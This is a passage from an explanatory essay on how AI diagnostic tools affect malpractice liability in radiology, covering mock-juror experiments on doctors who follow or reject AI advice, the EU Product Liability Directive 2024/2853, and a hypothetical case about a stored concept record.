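*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, experts said there were few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. HLC's law firm overview, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, also finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. No well-known ruling on radiology or pathology AI seems to have depended on a heat map or a list of concepts, though a settled or unpublished case could easily have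 gone unnoticed.

There are several likely reasons for the lack of rulings:

- **Settlements:** only a fraction of malpractice lawsuits reach a jury, and a settlement leaves no judgment about the evidence.
- **Time:** by Berlin's count for the Chicago area, the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Counting from FDA's authorisation of ContaCT in 2018, similar delays would put the first suits between 2022 and 2028 or later, and judgments later still.
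- **Claims against the doctor alone:** a patient can argue from the film itself that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, without proving anything about the software.

Radiology malpractice payments are large even without AI. They averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, nearly double the earlier average, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Hospitals and developers can agree by contract how to share such costs. Mello and Guha suggest that developers could pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. A stored explanation might then become evidence in a dispute between a hospital and a developer, even if the patient never sees it.

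### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

Because there are few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020 with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. They analysed the answers of 1,356 after excluding the others, most of whom had failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

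Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher ratings suggesting less liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with adults in the United States and Germany. They also recruited German physicians, because medical experts have so much influence in German courts.

| Average rating | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Rejected AI, standard dose | Rejected AI, unusual dose |
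|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | about 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Following the AI therefore affected the rating more than following standard practice did, although legal scholars had predicted that physicians would face greater risk if they followed unusual advice. Among US adults in 2023, the two effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. All the groups still rated the physician lowest for rejecting standard advice from the AI.

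These ratings apply only loosely to image reading because they concern a drug dose. The average rating of 3.87 also doesn't show how many people would have found the physician liable. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that participants heard no opposing experts. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI was wrong whenever the physician followed it and right whenever he rejected it. Participants may have punished him for ignoring advice that nobody could have known was good at the time.

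### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the same problem with medical images and asked for a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The 652 people in the first case and 682 in the second were split at random among five versions. The results come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

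| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors knew that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality when the AI had found it than when no AI was used, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, their judgments did not differ significantly from those with no AI.

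Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case. The reductions in the cancer case were smaller and, with about 136 people in each group, could easily be chance. Bernstein's team suggests that hearing about the AI's mistakes makes jurors more forgiving of human ones. That explanation fits the 50% error rate better than the 1% rate. An all-clear that is wrong only 1% of the time sounds very reliable, so jurors may have concluded that a bleed missed by both the AI and the radiologist must have been hard to see.

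The 50% figure doesn't clearly excuse the radiologist either. If half of the AI's alarms are correct, a patient with an alarm has a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. The jurors were still more lenient, so they may have taken the figure as a sign that the AI was unreliable without working out what it meant for this patient.

In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged the brain bleed case again. The AI flagged the bleed, the radiologist rejected the flag, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she read the scan first without the AI's result and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

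The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result in both versions, but she fared better when the record showed that she had formed her own opinion first. A real jury might be less impressed if the patient's lawyer argued that she had looked twice, once with a correct warning in front of her, and still missed the bleed. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results can help a hospital choose a workflow and decide whether to settle a claim.

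The penalty for disagreeing with the AI could encourage doctors to defer to it. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. Deferring is risky for patients, since radiologists in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormalities.

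None of these experiments varied an explanation. Researchers could give all the jurors the brain bleed case and show one group only the AI's flag, another the flag with a box around the bleed, and a third the flag with a box on a harmless part of the skull. Berlin's observation suggests that a box around the bleed would make the radiologist look worse. A misplaced box might protect her, because it would give her a reason to reject the flag. The experiment should also include cases where the AI is wrong but its explanation looks sound, to test whether jurors accept that as an excuse.

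Doctors' organisations are asking mainly for other kinds of protection. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when patients are injured by AI products that the physicians used as intended. The association also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The error rates in Bernstein's experiment are performance data of this kind, and the only information about the AI's reliability that researchers have shown to affect these verdicts.

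### The EU Product Liability Directive

European Union law will soon make claims against developers easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces will still apply to older products, including many systems already in hospitals. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

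The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in the text prepared for signature, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. It expressly counts software as a product, whereas American courts have been unsure whether software is one. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) adds that this includes cloud software and that AI providers count as manufacturers. A contract cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a licence like HeartWise's would not protect the manufacturer from a patient's claim under the directive.

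A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but several rules help her:

- **Disclosure:** if her claim is plausible, the manufacturer must hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can order it to present complicated evidence in an understandable form, and may require it to compile new documents from what it holds.
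- **Refusal:** if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules:** the court also presumes a defect if the product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. An example is a product that lacks the logs the law requires.
- **Complexity:** if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case difficult.

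The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

The directive does not cover a doctor's carelessness, which remains a matter for national law. But if a defective product and a doctor's mistake together cause harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. It may then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national rules.

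### How a concept record might be used

No court has applied these rules yet, so the following analysis uses a hypothetical example. Suppose the heart-failure system is a concept bottleneck model that enters the European market in 2027. It misclassifies an old scar as fluid and gives a 76% probability of heart failure. The radiologist agrees, and unnecessary treatment injures the patient. The hospital has stored the model's concepts and their values in a concept record, which includes "effusion 0.9".

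The patient's expert looks at the film and finds a scar. He sets "effusion" to 0 in the model's formula, and the probability falls to 25%. The patient has now identified the false finding and shown that the system's answer would have been "no" without it. American claimants often can't explain how an error occurred in this way.

She still has to prove that the product was defective, because even a safe system will sometimes be wrong. If her claim is plausible, she could ask the manufacturer for its test results on patients with scarred lungs and for similar complaints from other hospitals. If the system confused scars with fluid in half of those patients, the record and the test results would make a strong case. If a court ordered the manufacturer to disclose the results and it withheld them, the court would presume a defect.

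The hospital may be the only party with the concept record. The directive doesn't harmonise disclosure by third parties, so national law would determine whether a patient who sues only the manufacturer can get the record from the hospital. If the EU AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable comes to apply to medical devices, she could also argue that a system with no usable explanation failed to meet a mandatory safety rule, though the court would have to agree that the rule was meant to prevent her kind of injury.

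The manufacturer could use the same record in its defence. If the patient had an effusion caused by pneumonia, the record would show that the system recognised every feature correctly. The manufacturer could argue that a probability of 76% means about 24 in 100 such patients don't have heart failure, and that she was one of them.

The manufacturer might also point out that the radiologist saw "effusion 0.9" on the screen and could have corrected it. This would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because the radiologist's failure is an act of a third party. According to the recitals, a warning to check every concept would not make an otherwise defective product safe either. The argument about the radiologist could matter later if the manufacturer tried to recover money from the hospital.

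A manufacturer doesn't necessarily benefit from selling an opaque system instead. Without a concept record, the patient would find it harder to prove what went wrong, but easier to persuade the court that proof was excessively difficult and that showing a defect was likely should be enough. She might lose that advantage if a clear record let her prove her case in the ordinary way. In the United States, by contrast, a patient who can't explain the error may lose.

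Either side can rely on the record only if it faithfully shows what the system responded to, and the effusion score might carry hidden information about the X-ray machine. An expert could test for this by running the system on altered copies of the film, if the manufacturer had kept the version of the system used that day. Without such a test, a court that accepted "effusion 0.9" at face value might clear a manufacturer whose system had responded to the portable machine instead.
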